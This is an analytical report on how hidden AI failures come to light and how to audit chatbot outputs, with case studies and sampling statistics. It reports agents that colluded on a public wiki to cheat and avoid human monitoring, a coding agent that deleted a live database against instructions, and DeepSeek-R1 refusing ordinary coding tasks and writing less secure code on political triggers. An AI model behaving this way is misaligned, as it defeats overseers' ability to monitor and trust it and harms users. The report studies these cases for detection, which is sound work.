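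Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found an even earlier signal in the records of 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as at other times, though the ratio later settled at around 2. In the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports, the link did not cross the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn.

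The comparison probably makes spontaneous reports look worse than they were. Patadia and colleagues searched the reports for "acute myocardial infarction" and two narrower terms, but not for plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed many early heart attacks. According to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the side effects reported for rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. The studies of medical records also had the advantage of hindsight, because both teams knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick out that pair from thousands of others. In addition, the method behind the figure of 4.5 did not correct for how ill the patients already were.

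People can still draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A clinical trial had already found in 2000 that 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. People explained the gap by supposing that naproxen protected the heart.

Reports about rofecoxib increased sharply after its danger became widely known. Patadia and colleagues found 2,422 reports of heart attacks in the World Health Organization's database, and 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the drug's withdrawal but that people reported only after the publicity. The largest increases came in 2006 and 2008, when the drug had been off the market for years and lawyers were filing many of the reports. The count was therefore a poor measure of current danger, because it rose most when nobody was taking the drug.

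A chatbot's slurs are like thalidomide's effects, because even one or two cases give people a reason to look for a cause. A tendency to soften women's cover letters is more like rofecoxib's effect, because it makes an ordinary event slightly more frequent. The developer's log of conversations is the nearest equivalent of medical records, since it is kept whether or not anybody suspects a problem. But it may be less useful than a patient's record, which includes the heart attack, because it won't show that a tenant's rent went up under a clause the chatbot's summary left out.

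### When examples exaggerate

People can just as easily conclude too much from examples that do spread. Suppose a chatbot insults users in 1 in 100 million messages. ChatGPT handled about 75 billion messages a month in mid-2025, so at that volume the chatbot would produce 750 insults a month. If 1 in 500 of them went viral, a new one would spread roughly every three weeks. People who follow AI news would get the impression that the chatbot is often abusive, even though a typical user would have to wait more than 70,000 years to be insulted.

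A screenshot also leaves out how the user got the answer. They may have told the chatbot earlier in the conversation to play a rude character, or asked the same question 40 times and posted the worst reply. A genuine output can therefore be very unlike what other people get.

When a distortion is visible only in aggregate, a viral example may not even show that it exists. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to pick either of two politicians, and 5,000 people each ask it to choose ten times. By chance, about ten people will get the same politician every time. Each of them has what looks like good evidence of bias, and they are far more likely to post than the thousands who got a mixture.

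Even a formal test can seem to confirm a false alarm. In July 2023, when users were already complaining that GPT-4 had become less capable, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many people shared the result as proof that the model was getting worse. But every number in the test was prime. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't, they found that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost nothing prime. Neither version was working out the answer. The model's behaviour had changed, so the users may have noticed something real, but it hadn't lost an ability to recognise primes.

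Claims can also gain authority as they spread. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 blog post in which the AI Incident Database wrote that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". The post was an informal round-up of recent incidents, but four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Even so, the claim may well be true.

### What counts can support

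A count of public examples does set a minimum for the base rate. If a database holds six genuine and separate cases, at least six occurred, and dividing by exposure gives the lowest possible rate. This minimum is often too low to be useful. Six cases among Mengesha and colleagues' 12 million conversations come to 1 in 2 million, but they estimated the failure rate at about 1 in 3. The minimum can also be wrong if the database lists the same event twice. Mengesha and colleagues think under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates will usually give a safe minimum.

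Counts can sometimes reveal a trend even when nobody knows the visibility. The ratio between the counts from two periods is:

count₂ / count₁ = (N₂ × r₂ × v₂) / (N₁ × r₁ × v₁)

If visibility is the same in both periods, it cancels out, and dividing the growth in visible examples by the growth in exposure gives the change in the base rate. Suppose posts about a chatbot inventing sources triple in a year while its traffic doubles. If people are as likely to post about an invented source as before, the base rate has risen by half. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers.

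But visibility often changes when people most want to know the trend, because a shocking case or a lawsuit prompts more people to report. Sorting reports by when the event happened instead of when the report arrived can help. Patadia and colleagues did this for rofecoxib and found that the wave of reports was mostly about old heart attacks. It also helps to check whether reports of unrelated failures rose at the same time, as they would if people were just paying more attention to AI. Researchers who counted signs of scheming in posts on X made a similar comparison. Some caution is sensible even with these checks. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which has collected voluntary reports of aviation problems for decades, says they can't be used to estimate either the total frequency of a problem or a stable trend.

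The measure of exposure can matter as much as the count. Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, more than in any earlier period they identified. Relative to the availability of deepfake software, however, the rate was close to its long-term average. They measured availability by how many users had bookmarked eight popular programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and they couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen or the bookmarks had just increased faster than the incidents.

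An authentic example of a striking failure shows at most that the failure is possible. That can help people who test models, because they may not have thought to test for it. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Every test involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still fail when there is no attacker. The catalogue contains 92 failures of that kind, including one in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

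## How known distortions came to light

Another way to test the argument from silence is to look at AI systems that were eventually shown to have been behaving oddly and check what the public had seen before then.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's model at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday. "Sycophancy" is the field's usual word for excessive flattery and agreement.

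The public had noticed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes a controversy over the chatbot's manner. On 30 April, the programmer Simon Willison called it a big story in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and said that several journalists had already contacted him.

This case strongly supports the argument from silence. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it, but users noticed the change within days.

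The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. None of the checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial had responded well.

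Users liked the model in the trial but complained about it a few days later. One likely reason is that an A/B test averages over all users. If nine people in ten enjoy being flattered, the average goes up even if the tenth is irritated. But a few people who object can make the problem visible by publicly posting the most ridiculous replies they received.

User approval was probably also part of the cause. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. If a model has learned to win approval, a trial that relies on approval is unlikely to reveal the problem.

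Public posts may not have been the only way the problem came to light, since OpenAI was also monitoring usage and private feedback that weekend. The case is less reassuring about milder flattery. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If one of them had made the model slightly more flattering, the tests of the time would probably have missed it, and users would have had no absurd replies to post.

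### A month of worse answers from Claude

From 5 August to 4 September 2025, a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. Another bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes these dates from the company's notice.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults in the systems that run the models: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. A user could spot odd characters in a single answer, but a tendency to choose slightly worse responses shows only across many answers, because any one answer could just be a poor one.

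Users complained throughout this period, but according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives a poor answer 5% of the time and a bug spoils another 1%. Someone who sends 26 messages a week would get about 1.6 poor answers instead of 1.3, and could hardly notice. A programmer who sends 500 requests a day would get 30 instead of 25, and might start to suspect something after a week or two, although a run of harder tasks would look much the same.

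The users who complained were right that something was wrong, but Anthropic rejected one theory some of them had about the cause. In its technical report, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. People can therefore correctly notice that a model has changed and still be wrong about why.

Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug began, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Users noticed the problems before the developer did, as they had with GPT-4o, but their complaints took weeks instead of days to lead to an explanation.

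People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, which is part of why real declines are hard to recognize. They said it about GPT-4 in 2023, and a widely shared test seemed to confirm it but had been measuring something else. A person reading complaints about Claude in mid-August 2025 had no good way to tell whether the model had really got worse. Anyone who doubted the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, however, could check by reading a few of its replies.

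### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

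A typical user could easily have missed a 175% rise in the word "goblin", even though it means the word had become 2.75 times as common. Suppose, for illustration, that the word had originally appeared in one answer in 10,000. At 26 messages a week, a typical user would have gone from seeing it about every seven years to seeing it about every two and a half to three years. Across all of ChatGPT, at its mid-2025 volume, the word would have gone from appearing in 250,000 answers a day to nearly 690,000. That increase is large enough to see without statistics, but only OpenAI had the records that would show it.

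At this point OpenAI didn't find the goblins especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and a new analysis looked at where the words were appearing. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and in one of them, "Nerdy", the model was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Relative to the number of responses, goblin mentions were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

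OpenAI then looked for the cause in its training data. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy style. As goblins became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins became training examples.

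The search also found tics that weren't in the original request, including mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to use them. By then, many examples were public. Futurism collected posts from people whose coding assistant called bugs "goblins" and "gremlins", including one conversation log with nearly a dozen mentions. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, a report in *Wired* drew attention to the instruction, which also banned mentions of pigeons unless they were relevant. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026, about five months after its first count.

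People noticed the goblin references before anyone counted them. Counting then showed how much the habit had grown, where it was concentrated and which reward had caused it, none of which a collection of screenshots could have shown.

The discovery also depended on some luck. "Goblin" is a funny word, so a researcher who saw it a few times remembered it. If the same reward had favoured "sensible" or "robust", probably nobody would have asked for a count. A developer could detect such a change by comparing the frequency of every word before and after each launch. That would still miss a distortion expressed in ordinary words, such as a slight tendency to favour the more expensive of two insurance plans.

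### Less secure code for Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download and run. Most early public research on the model tested whether it could be made to break its own rules or whether it would take the Chinese government's side on openly political questions. A biased reply to a political question is easy to recognise and post.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, examined a less obvious question, whether politically sensitive words affected the security of R1's code even when the words were unrelated to the task.

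They wrote 50 programming tasks, on subjects such as databases and cryptography, and 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and others added a detail, for example that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination of task and instructions five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A judge model, a language model that labels other models' outputs, then scored each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 of the answers, and the judge's verdict on whether the code was vulnerable matched the person's 91% of the time.

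R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions had no added words, and in 27.2% when they said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

A programmer in Tibet could not have noticed this. Nearly three-quarters of the code would still have been secure, and the flaws in the rest would have looked like the mistakes that every coding model makes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 19% and 27.2%, someone would have had to suspect that the word "Tibet" mattered, collect about 400 pieces of code written with the phrase and 400 without it, and check the security of all 800.

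This pair of figures is weaker evidence than it first appears. Each version of the instructions received only 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, and the answers are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But with 121 versions, roughly six would differ from the baseline at the usual 5% level even if none of the words had any effect, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline mentioned neither Tibet nor industrial control systems. The natural comparison is with an industrial control system with no location given. CrowdStrike lists that phrase among the ones it used but gives no figure for it, and Lawfare, which seems to have noticed the omission, could only assume that the results were less bad.

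The wider pattern is more convincing than the single comparison. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It is unlikely that chance alone would produce this result for just the subjects that the Chinese government is most sensitive about. Errors by the judge model would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create one, unless the judge itself reacted to the political words in the code.

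CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete web app, in a request about Uyghurs that contained several of the sensitive terms. The app worked, and it had a sign-up form, a welcome page and a panel for managing accounts. But R1 had left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club website instead, the flaws were milder. The owner of the first app would see that it worked and have nothing to complain about until someone stole the data.

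Users could have noticed one of the effects on their own, because a flat refusal to write an ordinary program is odd enough for a single user to post about. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow matter changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, but it could not test this. The finding came out ten months after the model's release, and the researchers didn't need DeepSeek's help because they could run the model themselves. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders can send the same kind of test requests, but they can't be sure whether the developer's filters are affecting the answers.

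### Misbehaviour inside the company

Some odd behaviour never reaches the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. OpenAI let some of its own staff use it, saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole run of work, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

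The lack of public examples from this model was not evidence that it behaved normally, because the public didn't have access to it. People often speak of "OpenAI's models" or "Claude" as if the released versions were the only ones, but developers now also run many agents internally, for research and testing, where customers don't see them.

The episode also shows that a developer's tests can miss problems, just as users can. These failures were discovered during real work, and OpenAI reviews ChatGPT conversations because real use can reveal problems that tests miss.

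### Thousands of public posts that hardly anyone read

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing used DseWiki, a German-language programmers' wiki that anyone can edit, as a message board. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. While working on timed research questions, the agents posted answers for one another and advice on cheating and avoiding human monitoring. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, counts about 18,000 posts.

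Other counts differ mainly because they cover different sites. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki in their Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number there at roughly 17,000, with the rest of the 18,000 edits spread over several smaller sites.

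| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | The agents posted on DseWiki for the first time |
| 16 June | Their activity jumped, and they began to message each other directly |
| 19 June | An agent noticed that someone was deleting pages and made a backup |
| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site |
| 22 June | The posts stopped abruptly, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July |
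| 26 June | Thirty-three OpenAI-linked addresses visited the site |
| Late August | Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts |
| 4 September | Reuters and the researchers published |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirmed the incident |

Anyone could have read most of these messages while the agents were writing them. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Yet the first news story appeared more than three months after the first post.

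At least one outsider, a moderator of the wiki, noticed the pages and began deleting them in June. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the site's operator spent hours cleaning up. It isn't clear whether the moderator realised that AI agents had written the pages. Spam is common on old wikis, and a person who takes something for spam deletes it and does nothing more about it. The posts had passed the first of the six filters, detection, and then apparently failed at attribution or disclosure.

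It is less clear what OpenAI knew and when. According to Seetharaman and Satter, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with another, a July attack by a different group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Visits recorded in the wiki's logs suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew by 21 June, almost eleven weeks before the news broke. Both could be true if staff found the site in June and senior officials heard about it later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company's statement did not say what it had known or when.

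TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that no automated monitoring detected the agents. That is hard to reconcile with the logs. People at OpenAI are unlikely to have found a nearly abandoned German wiki by accident, and the posts stopped the day after their first visit. An alert, an employee reading through records or a message from outside could have led them there. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. If the researchers have interpreted the logs correctly, OpenAI took four weeks to notice them.

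OpenAI says it didn't tell the public about the wiki because it had treated the episode as research. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident and disclosed it publicly because it breached security at two companies. OpenAI saw the wiki as another instance of *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, which it normally describes in research publications. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, and adds that the European code of practice OpenAI has signed doesn't clearly cover a dormant wiki full of agents' posts.

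Some people inside OpenAI seem to have wanted to say more. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had been pressured to keep quiet, according to Nolan, but OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anybody. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't give the date. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer. A later letter from Representative Casar's office quotes a footnote in OpenAI's reply that mentions earlier activity in May, but this may refer to the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which first got onto the internet that month.

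Once the story was out, people quickly found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours. Five days after the first story, Von Arx's group had counted 23 previously unreported sites and another researcher had counted 18. One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts had set up in 2008. Many of these finds are only a few posts, and nobody has yet traced most of them to a particular company.

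The agents had made all of those posts by July, but people didn't know what to look for until September. A search of the news on 3 September would have found nothing about agents using public wikis to cheat, even though the posts were already online.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so how much the public hears about such behaviour still depends largely on what the company decides to release.

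### A list of discoveries

The table sorts the cases by the kind of behaviour and by how people discovered it.

| Case | Kind of behaviour | What the public had seen | How people discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Aggregate distortion, strong enough to produce striking failures | Many examples within days | Complaints from users, along with OpenAI's monitoring after launch |
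| Claude's serving bugs | Mostly aggregate distortion, with some striking errors | Complaints that looked like normal variation | Complaints, then an investigation by Anthropic |
| Goblins | Aggregate distortion | Complaints about tone, and later posts about goblins | Users and staff noticed, then OpenAI counted words |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Aggregate distortion and unseen omissions | Biased answers to political questions | A controlled comparison by an outside company |
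| OpenAI's long-running model | Probably unseen actions | Nothing, because only staff had access | OpenAI watched its staff use the model |
| Agents on the German wiki | Unseen actions | Thousands of public posts that hardly anyone read | Outsiders searched the web, apparently after OpenAI had found out |

Users' complaints helped uncover three of the six distortions and contributed nothing to the other three discoveries. In each case where complaints helped, the distortion was in a product with huge numbers of users, and at least some of the outputs looked odd on their own. This fits the idea that visibility matters more than the number of users, but six cases are far too few to prove it, and another writer could have chosen a different six.

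Nobody can calculate a detection rate from a list like this, because it includes only the distortions that people found, and the rate also depends on how many they missed. The six discoveries listed here could be out of a total of seven distortions or seven thousand.

The delays are misleading for a similar reason. Chatbots have had a mass audience only since late 2022, so a distortion that takes five years to find can't have been found yet. The delays we can measure will therefore be shorter than the typical delay. People took days to notice the flattery and ten months to find the DeepSeek effect, but that doesn't show that distortions usually come to light within a year.

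The list also leaves out false alarms. Users have presumably complained many times about changes that never happened, but companies rarely publish detailed reports about those episodes. The list therefore can't show how often widespread complaints turn out to be right.

When several people search for the same thing, the overlap between their finds can help estimate how much they have missed. If one person finds 18 sites and another finds 23, and they searched independently, the estimated total is 18 × 23 divided by the number of sites that both found. With an invented overlap of 14, they would have found 27 of about 30 sites. With an overlap of 6, they would have found only 35 of 69. In the wiki case the searches weren't independent, because many of the investigators were looking for names and phrases copied from the same German site. They would all have missed agents that left different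 traces, and the estimate would be too low. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Measuring a detection rate directly requires someone who knows about a distortion whether or not anyone else notices it. The experiments with slanted chatbots meet this condition because the researchers introduced the slant themselves, but they tested individuals in a single sitting, not a whole public over several months. A developer could come closer by giving a harmless verbal tic to a small share of its users and recording how long it took someone to post about it. The result would apply only to tics about as noticeable as the one tested.

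## How to design an audit of ordinary outputs

In an audit, the auditor decides what to count and collects outputs whether or not they look strange, so the results don't depend on anyone noticing odd behaviour or posting about it. An auditor who finds nothing has more reason to be reassured than someone who has seen no screenshots, because the auditor knows how many outputs they checked and roughly how likely the check was to find a problem.

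The design has seven steps:

1. Define a behaviour that people can count.
2. Choose the population of interactions that the result should describe.
3. Draw a random sample from that population.
4. Choose a comparison.
5. Label the outputs without knowing which group each one came from.
6. Correct the count for labelling errors.
7. Report an interval instead of a single number.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does most of this every day to measure what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Its paper *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Much of the method carries over from posts to chatbot answers.

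### Defining something countable

Auditors need to decide what "sexist" means in a particular output before they can count how often a chatbot is sexist. For the cover letters, a usable definition might be "the edit turns a claim of sole responsibility into a claim of shared responsibility". Two people who read the same letter should nearly always agree on whether this happened, and if they don't, the definition needs more work.

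In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, a study of chatbots' shopping advice, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) wrote their definitions into a codebook and practised on 593 real user queries. They excluded those queries from the data because they had adjusted the rules to fit them. Three people then labelled the same 852 queries as requests for commercial advice or not, and all three agreed on 89.3% of them. Because most of the queries were requests for advice, the labellers would often have agreed by chance. A score that allows for this was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

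A narrow definition can miss closely related behaviour. An auditor who counts only how often a chatbot changes "led" to "helped lead" will not notice that it also removes mentions of prizes from women's letters. Several narrow counts usually work better than a single vague one, although each extra count adds another chance of a false alarm.

The definition also determines what the auditor has to collect besides the outputs, such as the tenant's original lease or a log of an agent's actions.

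### Choosing and sampling the interactions

An audit result applies only to the set of interactions from which the sample was drawn. If the auditor writes 500 test questions in English, the result applies to those questions and perhaps similar ones, but not to a Korean teenager's requests for advice. A developer can sample the real conversations its model handles. Outsiders often use public collections of chatbot conversations, whose contributors tend to be unusually interested in technology.

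The auditor also has to decide what counts as one interaction. Dobi and colleagues weight each post by how often people saw it, because a forbidden image with a million views matters more than one with none. For a chatbot, the share of messages with a fault can differ greatly from the share of users who encounter one if a few people use the chatbot all day.

In a random sample, every interaction has a known chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. When a behaviour is rare, an auditor can sample more of the outputs that look risky, then give each of these less weight in the final estimate. Pinterest does this with risk scores from its own detection software. The scores affect only which posts the system samples, not how it labels them, and even a post with a very low score has some chance of selection. Reweighting could not correct for posts that had no chance of being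 selected.

Forgetting to reweight can badly distort the result. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a check of AI translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, that oversampled the passages most likely to contain mistakes. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 sampled passages, but the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9% after reweighting. The rate in the 500 riskiest passages was 28%, so checking only those would have made the translations seem much worse than they were.

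Public examples of chatbot failures are also a sample weighted towards the striking cases, but nobody knows the weights.

### Which comparison answers which question

A count on its own rarely shows that a behaviour is odd. If a chatbot softens 12% of women's cover letters, that could be bias, or it may soften everyone's letters at the same rate. The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to know.

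| Comparison | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | Did the update change the behaviour? | The old version may have had the same fault |
| Another company's model | Is this model unusual? | Both models may be odd, or the other one may be |
| Human work on the same task | Is the model worse than what it replaces? | People vary, and careful volunteers may do better than busy professionals |
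| The same prompt with one feature changed | Does that feature affect the output? | The change may bring something else with it |

To compare a model with an earlier version, an auditor should give both versions the same prompts. If the auditor compares real conversations from March with those from June, the users may have changed along with the model. Developers retire old models, so someone has to save the outputs, or the model itself, before anyone knows what will need checking.

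Human work is the most expensive comparison to include and the one researchers most often leave out. Alessa and colleagues, for example, had no human summaries to compare with the AI ones.

Changing one feature at a time is the best way to find a cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. When the researchers told models that they were a different company's product, the preference moved to that company. Comparing one company's model with another's could not have shown that this detail was responsible.

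Changing a brand's name in an audit can also change how well known the brand is. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had identical specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor's rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough to eliminate this preference. An auditor who replaced a well-known sponsor's name with an obscure brand's would therefore find a strong preference for the sponsor even if sponsorship had no effect. A fair test would swap the names of two equally well-known brands.

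### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no case of the behaviour. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no case in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't make very surprising:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for operations that have not yet gone disastrously wrong, and said it works for samples of more than 30.

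If an auditor checks 3,000 outputs and finds no abnormal behavior, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such behavior is 0.1%. At that rate, a billion conversations would include a million cases. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would have to check 3 million outputs and find no cases.

That is a lot of reading, but finding zero cases is unusually informative. Cook, who blogs about mathematics, points out that the uncertainty around zero shrinks in proportion to the sample size, while the uncertainty around a figure such as 40% shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 observations, the uncertainty is on the order of 1 in 10,000 around zero and 1 in 100 around 40%.

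The rule assumes the auditor would recognise every case. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the auditor can't recognise the behaviour at all, the rule gives no bound, however many outputs they read. Cook makes a similar point about planets outside the solar system. The first ones astronomers found were all huge, but nobody concluded that small ones were rare, because the instruments could detect only large ones.

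An upper bound is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using the bound "to be conservative" can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the auditor looked for 20 behaviours in the same 3,000 outputs and found none. Adding up 20 bounds of 0.1% suggests that as many as 2% of outputs could show at least one of the behaviours. But no output showed any of them, so the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1% for all 20 together. The paper recommends using Bayes' theorem to combine the data with what people already know, and reporting the whole range of plausible rates.

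### How many outputs a small shift needs

An aggregate distortion usually makes an ordinary feature slightly more common, so the auditor has to compare two rates. The number of outputs needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 10% to 11%, the formula gives just over 14,700 outputs per group.

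| Rate in the first group | Rate in the second group | Outputs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 58,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many outputs. The last row has the same relative increase as the third, but it takes 11 times as many outputs because the behaviour is rarer.

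An auditor should decide in advance the smallest shift that would matter. In Pinterest's system, each policy has a minimum detectable effect, and the system alerts an employee when a weekly change exceeds it. An audit of 500 outputs per group is unlikely to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 11%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule one out.

The formula assumes independent outputs, but repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of 117 questions three times. If repeated answers had a correlation of 0.5, the 351 answers from one chatbot would give about as much information about its overall rate as answers to 176 different questions. Repeats do show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. But an auditor who wants an overall rate and can make 3,000 requests should usually ask 3,000 different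 questions.

Sending the same prompts to both versions of a model can reduce the number of prompts needed, because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out.

### Labelling with an imperfect judge

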